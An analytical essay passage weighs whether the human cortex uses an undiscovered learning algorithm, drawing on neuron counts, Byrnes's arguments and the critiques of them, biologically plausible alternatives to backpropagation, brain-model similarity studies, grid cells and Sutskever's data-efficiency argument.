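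If the short evolutionary distance between humans and other apes left little time for new machinery to evolve, perhaps evolution mostly made more of the old kind. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way of counting neurons that makes this idea testable. Her team breaks brain tissue down into an even suspension of cell nuclei, uses a marker to count the neuronal nuclei in small samples, and multiplies to estimate the total. Rodent species with larger brains have larger neurons, and so fewer per gram. Across primate species, neurons stay about the same size, and their number grows roughly in proportion to brain weight.

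In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), Herculano-Houzel calculated what these trends imply for a brain of 1.5 kilograms. A rodent brain of that weight would have about 12 billion neurons and a primate brain about 93 billion. Her team's count for humans was 86 billion. The human brain therefore has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size, roughly three times as many as a chimpanzee's.

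The human brain can support the case for scaling, because a threefold enlargement of an existing design, with perhaps a modest amount of retuning, came with language, mathematics and engineering. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* went further, suggesting that rat brains may already contain all the fundamental insights. Enlarging brains then required extra blood vessels and protection against cancer, while a researcher who wants a larger network can "just change one number" and buy more chips.

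But evolution scaled up a brain. If the transformer is a different and worse kind of learner, making it larger need not have the same effect, just as enlarging a rodent's brain to the size of a primate's would not give it as many neurons. The comparison with apes supports the claim that a good learning method can gain a great deal from size alone, but we can't tell whether the transformer is such a method by counting neurons. Beren Millidge argues in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022) that nobody can directly compare the neurons in a brain with the size of a machine learning model until the models do all the tasks that animals do.

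Brain size doesn't explain everything about animals either. African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, but nearly all of these are in the cerebellum. Herculano-Houzel puts the elephant's cortex at under 6 billion neurons, against 16 billion in the human one. This fits the idea that the cortex is what matters, but pilot whales are harder to reconcile with it. Another team, using a different counting method, estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. Whales may lack technology because they have no hands and live in water, in which case technology depends on more than brain size.

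Human achievement also depends on what people learn from one another. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* noted that a handful of modern humans who appeared among chimpanzees could not have produced modern society quickly, since it took a growing population about 300,000 years. Another cited the anthropologist James C. Scott to argue that farming grew directly out of how hunter-gatherers tended wild plants. If so, people got from the savannah to rockets through many small advances, with each generation building on what it inherited. Language models learn much of this accumulated knowledge from their training text. What people inherit from one another explains part of what humans have achieved, which weakens the evidence that the human brain contains something extraordinary. Some evidence remains, because no other ape built up such an inheritance.

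Evolution also bears on whether the core is simple. It proceeds by small changes, each of which has to be useful, or at least harmless, when it appears. A commenter argued from this that the brain's method must consist of many innovations that were each worth having alone, so we should not expect an all-or-nothing secret. Byrnes could answer that one innovation accounts for most of the benefit, a possibility the commenter acknowledged, or that the parts may have come to depend on one another later. Engineers improved the steam engine a piece at a time, for example, but a copy missing only the last piece won't run. Byrnes thinks that AI researchers already know most of the brain's other tricks, including feedback loops, learning from reward and learning by prediction, and use them wherever they help. In his view, that leaves the cortex's own algorithm to account for nearly all of the difference.

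### Not knowing how the brain learns

Byrnes has a practical test for whether anyone understands the cortex. A correct and complete theory of it would let someone write a program that sees, talks, reasons and founds companies. Dozens of theories about what the six layers do contradict one another, and people have built only toy simulations from them. He concludes that the cortex uses a very different kind of learning algorithm that no one has discovered yet.

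The "very different" part of the claim does not follow. A commenter replied that nerve cells are such strange devices that "it's not remotely obvious that we would recognize known algorithms" if the cortex were using them. The commenter also cited Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as writing that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". That is one researcher's opinion, and the commenter deferred to it without giving evidence. Even if Millidge is wrong, the brain could be using known algorithms without our recognizing them, just as a cash register that we can't open may add by the method children learn at school.

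In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard tools of neuroscience to study a simulation of a chip that ran early video games. Engineers knew exactly how the chip worked, but these tools did not reveal it. For instance, when the researchers removed transistors one at a time, they found some whose removal stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, from working. These transistors carried out simple general operations that the game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might mistake them for transistors dedicated to that game. If the cortex used something close to backpropagation, neuroscientists using the same tools might well miss it.

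The working-simulation test also has a weakness, which one of Byrnes's readers pointed out. A brain needs years of teaching and practice before it produces anything impressive, and children who grow up without human contact don't become scientists. Nobody has given a simulated cortex a body and ten years of schooling, so its failure doesn't prove the theory behind it wrong. Byrnes accepted part of this and reworded his claim to be about what someone could build from a correct theory, rather than what the simulations would do. He remained extremely confident that no upbringing would get today's toy models to invent language and science. He argued that people can do so with little help, citing deaf children in Nicaragua who had not grown up with a grammatical language and created one among themselves.

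Byrnes is probably right about the toy models, but a correct idea can look like a toy when it has only been tried at small scale. By his test, an observer in 1995 would have dismissed backpropagation, because the networks trained with it were still small and did modest things. One of the existing theories of the cortex might be in the same position today, in which case its principles have already been discovered but not yet tried at scale.

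More recent simulations reproduce the brain's activity much better but leave the question open. Stanford's *Building AI simulations of the human brain* describes Andreas Tolias's "digital twin" of the mouse visual cortex, which uses the same kind of algorithm as large language models and learns from recordings of mice. It can predict how neurons will respond to a new video. But a network can imitate the output of an adult mouse's cortex without learning the way the mouse did, so Byrnes can accept this work and still maintain that nobody knows how the cortex learns.

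The commenter who cited Millidge also argued that, since the transformer appeared, researchers have designed several quite different networks, such as RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, that match it without clearly beating it. To the commenter, this suggested that the details of the design matter little and that most of the gains come from scale. Another reader answered that the ceiling these designs share may instead be a limit of the whole approach. The observation fits both interpretations, because all of these networks learn by backpropagation, mostly from predicting the same sort of text. Deciding between the interpretations would require comparing these networks with a learner that works differently, and so far the only one at human level is the brain.

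### The premise about language models

Byrnes answers the charge that he argues from ignorance by saying that if the cortex used methods engineers already have, those methods should be able to do what people do, and he thinks they can't. His argument therefore rests on the claim that language models will never reach human abilities. In *Foom & Doom 1* he states this firmly ("not soon, not ever"), but says that he could be wrong and that he won't argue for it there. His reasons concern how people keep learning after childhood and how language models get their abilities by imitation. According to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his revised introduction still holds that today's models are not AGI, and that a focus on benchmarks hides how badly they plan and carry out long projects without help.

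Byrnes's favourite example is building a business. No AI can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, and he expects that no group of language models will do so even in 25 years. A reader objected that almost no human can do this either. Byrnes replied that he meant it as an illustration, not a definition, and chose it because people who watch benchmark scores tend to forget how much room for improvement remains. That is reasonable, but the example is better at showing that AI lacks something than at showing what it lacks. Another commenter remarked that Elon Musk could not have built a billion-dollar company at age five, and that he needed only more knowledge, not a new kind of brain, to do it later.

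Later results have weakened some of the evidence in the discussion. In mid-2025 a commenter who worked with mathematics reported that when he asked OpenAI's o3 model to prove anything difficult, it produced a false proof at least 95% of the time. A little over a year later, GPT-6 Astra's reported score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was nearly perfect. That test checks final answers rather than proofs, so the two results are not directly comparable, but it would be unwise to assume that language models can't learn mathematics. Byrnes has a stronger case with long unsupervised projects, since OpenAI's agents still could not finish most of the longer research tasks on their own.

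Even if language models do stop short of human ability, that would not show that the cortex has an undiscovered learning algorithm. The failure could come from a model's network design, its way of adjusting weights, its goal (predicting text, then earning rewards) or its data. The cortex might adjust its synapses by something like backpropagation while it learns from a moving body, under the control of inborn drives, and with a better way of storing lasting memories. The missing piece would then be a combination of known parts, or a better goal, which might take years to find but would not be the new learning algorithm that Byrnes expects.

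### "Someone would have found it"

Byrnes considers an objection, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that if a far better AI method existed, someone would have found it already. Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, and thousands of able people would become rich and famous if they discovered such a method. Byrnes concedes that it is rather rare for a very profitable technology to make a sudden leap that it could have made many years earlier, but he offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the hands.

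These are not close parallels, because nobody was spending billions of dollars to improve suitcases. Nuclear chain reactions are a more interesting example. Physicists could not have produced them much earlier, because they first had to learn how atomic nuclei behave. Byrnes uses this example to argue that if a gap in physics could delay nuclear power, a gap in some science that nobody can yet name could be delaying the next kind of AI.

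One objection is that spending so much money would surely have produced the answer by now. Byrnes replies that the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers, remains unproved despite a long-standing million-dollar prize and the lasting fame a proof would bring. He adds that an answer can be hard to find without being complicated. Many proofs are elegant once someone has found them, and statisticians were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework.

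A rough calculation by one of his readers also supports his argument. The number of AI papers per month has been doubling about every two years. If that continued for six more years, the total number of papers would grow to eight times its present size, so seven-eighths of the papers written by then would be ones that don't exist yet. If the crucial idea is equally likely to be in any of them, it is probably still to come. This assumption is generous, because a rising share of the papers make small improvements to language models, but the calculation does show why seventy years of AI research amounts to less searching than it sounds.

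So the objection does not refute Byrnes. A hidden method could exist, and the failure to find it is only moderate evidence that it doesn't. But his examples can't show that it does. He says his strongest answer is the human cortex, which he regards as proof that important insights about learning remain undiscovered. That answer depends on the cortex's method being new, which his critics dispute. Neuroscience's decades of failure to find the brain's core algorithm don't help him much, because, as another reader observed, neuroscientists may have failed because there isn't one.

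### One route among several

As an existence proof, the brain sets an upper limit on what general intelligence requires. At least for a system built like a brain, it can't require more than 20 watts of power, 750 megabytes of design information and a few decades of experience. This is a strong argument against the view that a machine could never be generally intelligent. It doesn't limit how different from a brain an intelligent machine can be, just as the existence of birds proved that flight was possible but not that it required flapping.

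Artificial networks already give some reason to expect more than one route to intelligence. The Transmitter notes that their neurons and synapses are drastic simplifications and that their training is nothing like a child's, yet their output often resembles a person's. They can write fluent prose, for example, so the brain's way of doing that is not the only one. Many scientists conclude that the biological details don't matter, but that goes too far for abilities that networks don't yet have. Greenblatt did not expect the first AGI to be brain-like, even if it turned out to be very different from a language model.

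A reader suggested to Byrnes that evolution found the core of intelligence by brute force, so reinforcement learning might find it again inside a language model. A long chain of thought can combine simple operations into more powerful procedures, and training rewards the procedures that work. Byrnes answered that people have designed every large-scale learning algorithm in AI so far, from the perceptron to the transformer, through deliberate research rather than blind search, and that he expects this to continue. The reader agreed about the past but pointed out that language models with reinforcement learning are far better at discovering algorithms than any earlier program. If reinforcement learning did find the core inside a language model, Byrnes would be right that intelligence has a core but wrong that language models can never acquire it.

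## Whether the cortex and trained networks work alike

Byrnes and his critics disagree about whether the cortex learns by a method that engineers don't yet have. Researchers can test this by comparing the rule that changes connections, what a single neuron computes, and the activity patterns that learning produces in brains and in trained networks. A large difference in any of these could be the missing principle if it also explains an ability.

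### Why backpropagation looks impossible in living tissue

Suppose a hidden neuron, meaning one between the input and the output, excites one output neuron with a weight of 0.5 and inhibits another with a weight of −2. On one trial the first output is too low by 1 and the second is too low by 0.5. To work out how the hidden neuron should have behaved, backpropagation multiplies each error by the weight that leads to it and adds the results:

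0.5 × 1 + (−2) × 0.5 = −0.5

The hidden neuron should have been less active, so backpropagation adjusts its incoming weights to make it so.

This is easy for a computer, which can look up any weight. In a brain, the axon carries pulses away from the cell, so the errors would have to come back through other connections. Those connections would also need strengths of 0.5 and −2, and would have to keep matching as learning changed the originals. There is no obvious way for information about one synapse's strength to reach another. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem, and Francis Crick raised it as early as 1989.

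Another difficulty is timing, because backpropagation has to keep every neuron's activity in memory until its backward pass. The cortex takes in new input all the time, and nobody has found convincing evidence that it stores its activity in this way. For tasks that unfold over time, the standard method also has to record every step and then work back through all of them.

The error's sign is also a problem, because the hidden neuron's error was −0.5 and a neuron can't fire fewer than zero pulses a second. Separate cells for positive and negative errors might solve this, if the brain has them.

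*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of learning methods, treats locality as the most important constraint, meaning that a synapse can respond only to signals that reach it. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which physiologists have measured in cells from the hippocampus, is one of the rules that fully satisfy this constraint. Under this rule, a synapse grows stronger if the sending cell fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, and weaker if it fires just after. Diehl and Cook used it to train a network with 6,400 excitatory neurons, which then recognised handwritten digits with 95% accuracy. But the rule doesn't take into account whether the final answer was right, and nobody has got comparable results from it on much harder tasks.

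### Random feedback

Feedback alignment doesn't require the two sets of weights to match. It sends the errors back through fixed random connections, and a chain of three artificial neurons shows why this can work.

Suppose the input and the correct output are both 1, and both weights in the chain start at zero. The random feedback weight is −1, and each step makes a tenth of the change the rule specifies. On the first trial the output is 0, so the error is 1 and the hidden neuron receives 1 × (−1) = −1. Its incoming weight falls to −0.1, which makes its activity −0.1 on the second trial. The outgoing weight changes by a tenth of the error times this activity, so it falls to −0.01. Both weights are now negative and their product is positive, so the output starts to move towards 1. With a feedback weight of +1, both weights would have become positive and the output would have moved the same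 way, because the forward weights adapt to whatever feedback the neuron gets.

Feedback alignment works much less well in deep networks. Al Mubasher and Awad cite a 2018 test in which it reached only about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*. They trained networks by both methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and found that the random feedback produced error signals of much lower rank, meaning they varied in fewer independent directions. If the errors that reach a layer of a thousand neurons vary in only ten directions, training can hardly explore the other 990.

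Later methods also train the feedback weights. In Kolen–Pollack learning, a forward connection and its feedback partner receive the same change at every step, and both decay slightly. If they decay by 1% a step, the difference between them also shrinks by 1% a step, leaving less than a hundredth of it after 500 steps. This works without measuring either connection's strength against the other's. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, a 50-layer network trained this way misclassified 23.9% of ImageNet's test pictures, compared with 22.9% with backpropagation. Another method, product feedback alignment, came within half a percentage point of backpropagation in an 18-layer network.

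Weight transport is therefore no longer a strong reason to doubt that the cortex can use something like backpropagation. But most of these methods closed the gap with backpropagation by making their feedback more like the feedback it uses, and they still need a separate backward pass. They show how brain tissue might imitate backpropagation, and give little hint of a better learning rule.

### Predictive coding

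Predictive coding began as a theory of vision. Rao and Ballard proposed in 1999 that higher visual areas predict the activity of lower ones, and that the lower areas send up only the prediction errors. Researchers who use predictive coding to classify images usually reverse the direction of the predictions, so that they run from the image to the label.

In such a network, a layer's activity may differ from what the previous layer predicts, and the total mismatch is

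E = ½ Σ (activity of layer k − prediction from layer k−1)²

The network receives a picture and its correct label, and the hidden neurons change their activity until E is as small as possible. The weights change only after that, each in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the mismatch at the receiving neuron. Both quantities are available at the synapse.

Take a chain with an input of 1 and two weights of 1, so that the hidden neuron and the output should both be 1, and suppose the correct output is 2. With the output held at 2 and hidden activity h,

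E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(2 − h)²

This is smallest at h = 1.5, which splits the error of 1 into two mismatches of 0.5. The first weight changes in proportion to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the second in proportion to 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, whereas backpropagation would have changed both equally. But if the researcher only nudges the output to 1.02, the hidden neuron settles at 1.01 and the two changes are 0.01 and 0.0101, which are almost equal. So predictive coding behaves like backpropagation when the nudge is tiny, but not when the output is set to the full answer.

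Predictive coding took a long time to work on large problems. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) reports networks of more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. Other researchers had got as far as Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet cut down to 100,000 small pictures. Then Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a ten-layer network on the full ImageNet. They nudged the output slightly towards the correct label and let the network settle, then nudged the output slightly away and let the network settle again. They calculated the weight changes from the difference between the two settled states. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of the test pictures, compared with 12.20% when the same network was trained with backpropagation.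 This goes well beyond the equilibrium propagation results that Al Mubasher and Awad described two months later, the best of which used a shrunken version of ImageNet.

The network's first guess was still correct for only about 66% of the pictures, far fewer than the best vision transformers get right. Comparing two settled states is hard to justify biologically, though a version that needs only one performed almost as well, with an error of 14.02%. Because the nudges were tiny, the method approximated backpropagation. The experiment therefore makes it more believable that a brain could learn the way engineers train networks, but it isn't evidence that the brain uses a better method.

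### Changing the activity first

Song, Millidge and colleagues at Oxford argued in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024) that this whole effort had the wrong goal. They regard the tiny nudges as an unnatural restriction. When a network instead receives the full answer, its neurons first settle into the pattern of activity they should have produced, and the weights then change to make that pattern permanent. They call this "prospective configuration" and propose it as a different principle of credit assignment.

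Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an injured ear. Backpropagation weakens the path from sight to sound. Part of that path also leads to smell, so the next time the bear sees the river, it expects salmon less, although that prediction was correct. In prospective configuration, the shared hidden neurons first become less active, which makes the prediction of salmon too weak. The network compensates for this error within the same learning step by strengthening the connection to smell.

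Song and colleagues found that prospective configuration helps most when a network must update its weights after every example, as an animal does. On pictures of clothing, a 15-layer network learned faster with prospective configuration than with backpropagation, and the gap was wider in deeper networks. The method also did better on CIFAR-10, on three classic reinforcement learning problems, and when examples were limited or the task kept changing.

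Song and colleagues also compared the two learning rules with how people learn. In one experiment, participants moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a stretch of trials with no force, some participants met the "blue" force against a red background. Their movements on the next blue trial changed substantially, even though the background had just been red. Song and colleagues' network reproduces this because the force activates the hidden neuron that represents the blue situation, and the network then learns about that situation. In the network that learned by backpropagation, this neuron stayed inactive, so none of its outgoing weights changed.

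The experiment is good evidence that feedback alters a person's neural activity before lasting learning occurs. It is weaker evidence against backpropagation, because the comparison network couldn't revise its activity once the feedback arrived. A language model can take a correction in its context window into account immediately, even though it was trained by backpropagation. Other researchers had also explained the same data with statistical models of how people infer their situation, which don't depend on any particular rule for how synapses change.

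How far the advantage extends is unknown. Letting the network settle before each update takes a lot of computation, and the version of predictive coding that reached ImageNet uses tiny nudges instead. In theory, Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks*, networks using prospective configuration converge to points where backpropagation would also stop, because the error is locally flat there. This suggests that the rule supports the efficiency claim but not the necessity claim, since it offers a faster or less disruptive way to learn rather than abilities that backpropagation can't produce.

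### A circuit for the errors

A learning rule that works on a computer still needs a plausible set of cells to carry it out in the brain. In *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) model these cells as two groups of pyramidal cells, the cortex's main excitatory neurons. In their model, cells in layer 5 represent the world, and cells in layers 2 and 3 carry error signals. The role given to layers 2 and 3 has some experimental support, since researchers have recorded responses to unexpected stimuli there in several parts of the cortex. Both kinds of signal run continuously in the model, so the circuit doesn't need to alternate between a forward and a backward pass.

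Max and colleagues trained model cortices with increasing numbers of areas to copy the behaviour of other networks. Their circuit matched backpropagation at every size, though the largest task, with five areas, was too hard for either. Two earlier models, which compute errors on the dendrites of a single cell type, did worse once errors had to cross more than two areas.

The model deals with the problem of phases, but Max and colleagues took shortcuts with the other two. They gave the feedback connections a noisy copy of the forward weights. They cite a mechanism by which random fluctuations could teach the connections those values, but left it out to save computation. They also let their error neurons send negative signals and did not address how real cells would do so. They tested the model on tasks that were small by machine-learning standards. The model makes predictions that experimenters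 can check, for instance that the cortex should favour a larger pool of representation cells over a larger pool of error cells.

Research on learning across time is less advanced still. In one promising idea, a synapse keeps a fading record of recent activity on both sides, called an eligibility trace, and a later signal about success or failure turns that record into a lasting change. Bellec and colleagues used such traces to train spiking networks to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, and the results came close to those of the standard method but did not match them. Al Mubasher and Awad think the gap between backpropagation and its alternatives is widest for learning across time.

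By late 2026 no rival learning rule had beaten backpropagation on a large task, and none of the surveyed rules had trained a language model on the scale of GPT. This counts less against the rivals than it seems to, because graphics chips are built for multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits backpropagation, and most of the alternatives run inefficiently on them. A rule could therefore work well in a brain but perform poorly in a data centre. However, chips that imitate neurons haven't made the alternatives competitive so far, and engineers who want a large spiking network usually train it on graphics chips with a version of backpropagation, then transfer it to the neuron-like chips.

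Whether the cortex is evidence for a missing principle depends largely on which learning rule it uses. If it approximates backpropagation, AI already has the rule. If it uses prospective configuration or another published rule, the principle has been discovered but not yet scaled up. These experiments can't exclude a rule that nobody has yet described, but they have removed one of the main reasons to expect one, which was that backpropagation seemed impossible in brain tissue.

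### One neuron and the network that imitates it

The claim that it takes five to eight layers of artificial units to match one living neuron comes from *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, by Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021). They used a detailed computer simulation of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites. They gave the simulated cell random input and trained artificial networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, their main network had seven layers and 9.2 million weights, though four layers did nearly as well. NMDA receptors make a dendrite's response strongly nonlinear. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to predict its firing.

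The number of layers also depends on how exact the imitation has to be. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, describes how Poirazi and Mel in 2003 predicted a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate with two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. The timing of each pulse is much harder to predict. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* describes a similar four-layer imitation that needed 31 million weights, mainly because it tracked time in steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. Because the extra weights reflect a stricter standard of copying, they are little evidence of how sophisticated the cell's computation is.

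Dendrites can do things that a single artificial unit can't, such as computing exclusive or, which means responding when either of two inputs is on but not when both are. For an artificial unit to do this, each input alone must push the total above the unit's threshold. Both together then push it higher still, so no choice of weights works. Some dendrites have calcium channels that respond most strongly to input near the threshold and less to stronger input, which lets a single cell solve the problem. An artificial network can solve it with a hidden layer of two units.

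In Beniaguev and colleagues' study, an ordinary deep network trained by backpropagation learned to do nearly everything the simulated neuron did. This suggests that existing methods can represent and learn the neuron's behaviour, and an engineer who needs it can add more units. The result does raise the estimate of how large an artificial network would have to be to match a brain, because one unit per neuron is too few. Replacing every neuron with 9.2 million weights would overestimate the size, since copying each pulse takes more computation than doing the useful part of the cell's job, just as emulating an old games console takes far more computation than the console itself did.

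Dendrites could still learn by a principle not yet discovered. If each branch received its own teaching signal, a cell could adjust some of its synapses without a backward pass through the whole network. Al Mubasher and Awad describe a rule of this kind, dendritic localized learning, that trains convolutional networks and transformers competitively on small image datasets. Nobody has yet shown it working on the full ImageNet dataset, so it is in the same position as the other alternatives to backpropagation.

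Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, give a more general reason to doubt that such details matter. They distinguish details that limit which algorithms a brain can use from details that only help it carry out whichever algorithm it has. In a computer, a shortage of memory rules out some programs, while the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't affect which program runs. Whittington and Dorrell guess that dendrites, ion channels and glia (the brain's supporting cells) are mostly of the second kind. They cite models that leave all of these out and still account for real cells, such as the ones that track which way an animal is facing. They admit that the thesis is "a long way from substantiated" and that the case is weak for vision, where nobody knows the brain's algorithm. They also set aside the question of how synapses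 learn, so the brain's learning rule could still be new even if they are right.

### How researchers score similarity to a brain

Researchers can compare the two more directly through the activity that learning produces. They give a person and a trained network the same audio or text, then fit a weighted sum of the features in one layer of the network to the response at each recording site in the brain. They use the weights to predict the responses to material they held back, and measure how closely the predictions match the actual responses. Because a brain responds a little differently each time, even a perfect model couldn't predict its responses exactly, so researchers divide the result by an estimate of the best possible one. If the predictions correlate with the responses at 0.3 and the best possible correlation is estimated at 0.4, the score is 0.75.

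Trained networks can predict activity in the cortex well. *Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* compared recordings from squirrel monkeys with networks trained to recognise speech, counting neural pulses in windows as short as 20 milliseconds. For most recording sites, the networks' middle layers predicted the activity better than a standard model based on how loud the sound was at each pitch. At some sites, they accounted for essentially everything that a model could explain. Since squirrel monkeys don't transcribe speech, the match probably arises because both they and the networks need features that are useful for analysing almost any natural sound.

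The best-known results for language come from *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021), which compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people who were reading or listening. In some of the data, the best transformers predicted nearly all of the explainable response to sentences. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict brain responses better, which suggested that the brain's language areas are predicting words too. Some untrained transformers, with random weights, also did surprisingly well, which seemed to hint that the transformer's design is naturally brain-like.

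Three years later, in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found much simpler explanations for a good part of this. Earlier studies had shuffled the recordings before splitting them into fitting and testing data. Brain activity changes slowly, so many test moments had close neighbours in the fitting data, and a feature that encoded only nearness in time scored higher than the language models. Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring moments together and focused on brain scans of people reading short passages. Here the untrained models added nothing to what sentence length and position in the passage explained. These two features, together with a fixed code for each word's meaning, accounted for most of what the trained models explained. A small remainder depended on context and sentence structure.

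So a high score by itself is weak evidence of how a model works. It shows that the model contains information from which a weighted sum can predict the brain's response, but that information may be as simple as the number of words in a sentence. A better test is to use the model to design something new. Whittington and Dorrell mention vision studies that used a network to create pictures meant to excite a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Sentence length and slow drift can't explain success in that kind of test.

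Recent studies make more careful claims. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped the internal features of fairly small language models into 270 clusters that tend to respond to similar material. The clusters predicted people's brain responses to stories and other natural language better than the models' ordinary activity did, especially in the association cortex, which combines information from several senses. Suppressing a cluster linked to an ability also made the model less likely to answer correctly in tests of that ability. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but only about the model, because researchers can't switch the matching area of a healthy person's brain on and off as precisely. Sun and colleagues say that their comparison does not imply biological equivalence.

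Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), reviewing the field in *Linguistics and Human Brain*, reach a similar view. They take a good match between a model and the brain as evidence that the model has captured some of the dimensions along which people process language, but they want evidence about timing, behaviour and cause before anyone claims a shared mechanism. They also worry that, because most studies use a few widely spoken languages, a match might reflect something peculiar to English or its writing system.

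If two different learners found the same good solution to the same problem, we would expect their responses to match. That would still count against the strongest version of the missing-principle argument, because it would mean that deep learning can find some of the brain's solutions without the brain's learning rule. But a match score covers only the abilities in use during the recording. A model could match every recorded brain response of a person listening to a story and still be unable to plan a journey or learn a trade.

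### The dispute over grid cells

Navigation seemed to provide a clearer case. Each grid cell, in a region next to the hippocampus, fires when an animal reaches one of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think these cells help the animal track its position from its own speed and turns. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to track a simulated rat's position in this way. About a quarter of the units in one layer developed grid-like patterns, though nobody had designed them in. The task itself seemed to require such patterns, so that any system that learned it well would develop them.

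Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* by training more than 11,000 networks on the same sort of problem. Most learned to keep track of position, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended on details such as how the researchers coded the correct answer during training, and some of those choices had no basis in biology. The task alone therefore doesn't produce grids. A researcher who knows what the brain looks like can adjust a network, even unintentionally, until it resembles the brain.

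Whittington and Dorrell think the missing ingredient is two simple biological facts: neurons can't fire at negative rates, and firing uses energy. For example, two neurons might have to represent an animal's position along a room and across it, with each coordinate measured from −1 to 1. If each neuron encodes one coordinate, it needs an average activity of 1 to keep its firing from going negative. If each encodes an equal mixture of the two, its signal runs from −1.41 to 1.41, so it needs an average of 1.41. The separate code uses less energy, so a network under pressure to save energy will tend to develop it. But if the animal never went into the corners, as in a round room, the mixed code would use no more energy than the separate one. The theory therefore predicts when cells should specialise. Whittington and Dorrell cite further work in which constraints like these, combined with the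 structure of the task, also produce the triangular pattern of grid cells.

This makes the resemblance less accidental than Schaeffer and colleagues' results might suggest, although researchers still choose which constraints to include, knowing what real grid cells look like. It also means a network has to copy less biology. Non-negative activity and a penalty on large values are both standard options in deep learning, so neither is an undiscovered principle.

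The design of the network also matters. Whittington and Dorrell describe networks that have to remember sequences. A plain recurrent network, which passes its own activity from one step to the next, learns to keep each item in a separate slot, much as cells in the prefrontal cortex seem to. A network that can write to an external memory solves the same task with a position-tracking code like the one around the hippocampus. Both networks learn by adjusting weights to reduce an error, so here the difference between two brain areas comes from the kind of memory available and not from a different learning rule.

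## The argument from how little data people need

Data efficiency is how much ability a learner gains from a given amount of experience. Unlike comparing learning rules or brain activity, measuring it doesn't require looking inside the learner. People seem so far ahead of language models on this measure that some researchers infer that people have a better way of learning, whatever its mechanism.

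Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in November 2025 in a conversation with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI models generalise far worse than people, meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new cases.
2. Evolution may explain people's advantage in seeing, hearing and moving, because their ancestors needed these abilities for many millions of years.
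3. Evolution can't explain an advantage in mathematics and programming, which are too recent.
4. People nevertheless learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably.
5. So people probably have a better general method of learning.

Sutskever said that "people might have just better machine learning, period." He thinks some principle of machine learning explains this and has opinions about what it is, but said he could not discuss them freely, so outsiders have no specific principle to test.

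### The premises

To illustrate the first premise, Sutskever described asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction as much data as the model and knows much less, but Sutskever thinks the teenager understands what they do know more deeply and would not make such mistakes. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thinks another student who also does very well, but after only 100 hours of practice, will probably have the better career.

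These are anecdotes, and Sutskever offered another explanation for part of the gap. Companies choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, and their researchers may take ideas from the public tests on which they want the next model to score well. Test scores would then rise faster than usefulness, and a better choice of tasks might correct this without any new principle. Error rates also change quickly. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October 2026. The amount of data people need is firmer evidence, since even Amodei grants that they learn from far fewer words than models do.

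Evolution plausibly gave people a head start in perception. Sutskever recalled LeCun's remark that people learn to drive in about ten hours, and answered that a learner driver already sees extremely well. He said that at five he was excited about cars and could probably recognise them well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time in his parents' house and seen little variety.

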